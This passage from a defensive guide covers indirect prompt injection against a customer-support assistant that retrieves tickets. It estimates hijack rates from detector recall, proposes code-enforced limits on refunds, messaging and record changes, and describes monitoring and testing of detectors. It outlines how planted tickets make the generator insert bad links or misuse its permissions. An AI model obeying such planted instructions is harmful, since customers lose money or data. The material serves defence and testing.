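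An output check works best when the company can list what may or must not appear in an answer. The router company could compare every web address and phone number in an answer with its approved list. This would stop the address in the malicious ticket however the attacker had phrased the instruction, but it would miss a false statement that refunds expire after three days, because that statement contains no web address or phone number to compare.

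### From missed attacks to permissions

A recall figure becomes more useful when the company converts it into events per month. Suppose attackers send 50 malicious tickets a month, each missed ticket enters 20 prompts before someone removes it, and the generator obeys it in one prompt out of ten. The expected number of hijacked answers is

50 × (1 − recall) × 20 × 0.1

The company could enter its recall from the fixed test, say 90%, and then a lower figure from the adaptive test, say 50%:

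| | Recall of 90% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious tickets missed | 5 | 25 |
| Prompts that contain one | 100 | 500 |
| Times the generator obeys | 10 | 50 |

The multiplication by 20 applies only to stored documents, because a missed ticket keeps hijacking answers until somebody finds and removes it, while a missed question affects only one conversation. Halving the time to removal would halve the number of hijacked answers, and may be easier than halving the miss rate.

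If an assistant only answers questions, ten hijacks a month could result in ten customers seeing a bad link. That is serious if the link leads to a page that collects card details, but the output check should remove most such links, and the company can write to anyone who received one. Many companies could reasonably accept that risk.

If the same assistant can issue refunds of $150, ten hijacks could cost $1,500 a month, and 50 could cost $7,500. If it can email the customer database to an outside address, the average number of hijacks hardly matters, because a single one can expose every customer's data. Even a far better system, with 99% recall and a generator that follows only one in 100 of the malicious instructions that reach it, would have 0.1 expected hijacks a month. If hijacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%.

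Input filtering can't make that last permission safe, so the company should restrict what the assistant is able to do. Code outside the language model has to enforce the limits:

| Permission | Possible result of a hijack | Limit enforced in code |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | A false statement or a harmful link | Show only approved addresses and phone numbers |
| Send messages | Private data goes to an outsider | Send only to the contact details on the account of the customer who asked |
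| Issue refunds | The company pays an attacker | Pay only to the original card, up to a monthly limit |
| Change or delete records | Lost or altered data | Require an employee's approval and keep a copy of the old record |

The application could also suspend the last three permissions whenever a prompt contains a ticket or other text written by an outsider. This would be inconvenient, since many useful requests involve a ticket. But the company could start with this rule and later relax it for actions that are easy to reverse.

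Deep and colleagues recommend restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until someone has verified their defences. That makes sense for the attacks they tested, which came from users. The restriction gives much less protection against indirect injection, because a trusted employee can ask an honest question and retrieve a ticket that an attacker wrote.

### After the assistant goes live

The output check also helps monitor the input filter. Each time the check removes an unapproved address from an answer, either the generator made the address up or the input filter missed something. An employee can tell which by searching for the address in the chunks the application used. For every answer, the company should therefore store the identifiers of those chunks, their scores, and the versions of the detector and generator. It should protect these records as well as it protects the tickets.

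The company can also run its planted attacks every week in the copied index, where no customer will see them. If the number caught suddenly drops, a parser may have broken or a detector may have stopped running.

When an attack gets through, the company should first remove the ticket and find every answer that used it, so that it can contact the customers who received one. It should then find out where the attack could have been stopped. The extractor may have dropped part of the text, the detector may have given it a low score, or the filter may have let it pass during an outage. Each of these failures needs a different fix, and lowering the threshold would catch only some of the attacks that scored too low. The company should also add the attack to its tests. If it trains the detector on that attack too, it needs to write new ones of the same kind for testing, or the next score will mostly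 measure what the detector has memorized.

A change to the system can undo earlier results even when no attacker is involved:

- **A new model.** Fomin's method caught 98.9% of the attacks in one collection when it read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and none of them with Qwen 3.5 2B. A new generator can also obey instructions that the old one ignored, so the company has to repeat the pipeline test even if it keeps the same detector.
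- **A new parser.** When Liu removed the field names from tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. A parser that adds field names could have the opposite effect.
- **A new kind of document.** One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly every attack in most fields but only 43.5% of those in text about code. If the router company starts to index configuration files, its old recall figure won't apply to them.

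Before each change to the filter, the company should run the old and new versions on the same test set and compare the results for each language, file type and attack family. If the new version catches more attacks overall but misses most of those in PDFs, the company can keep the old version for PDFs until it finds out why.
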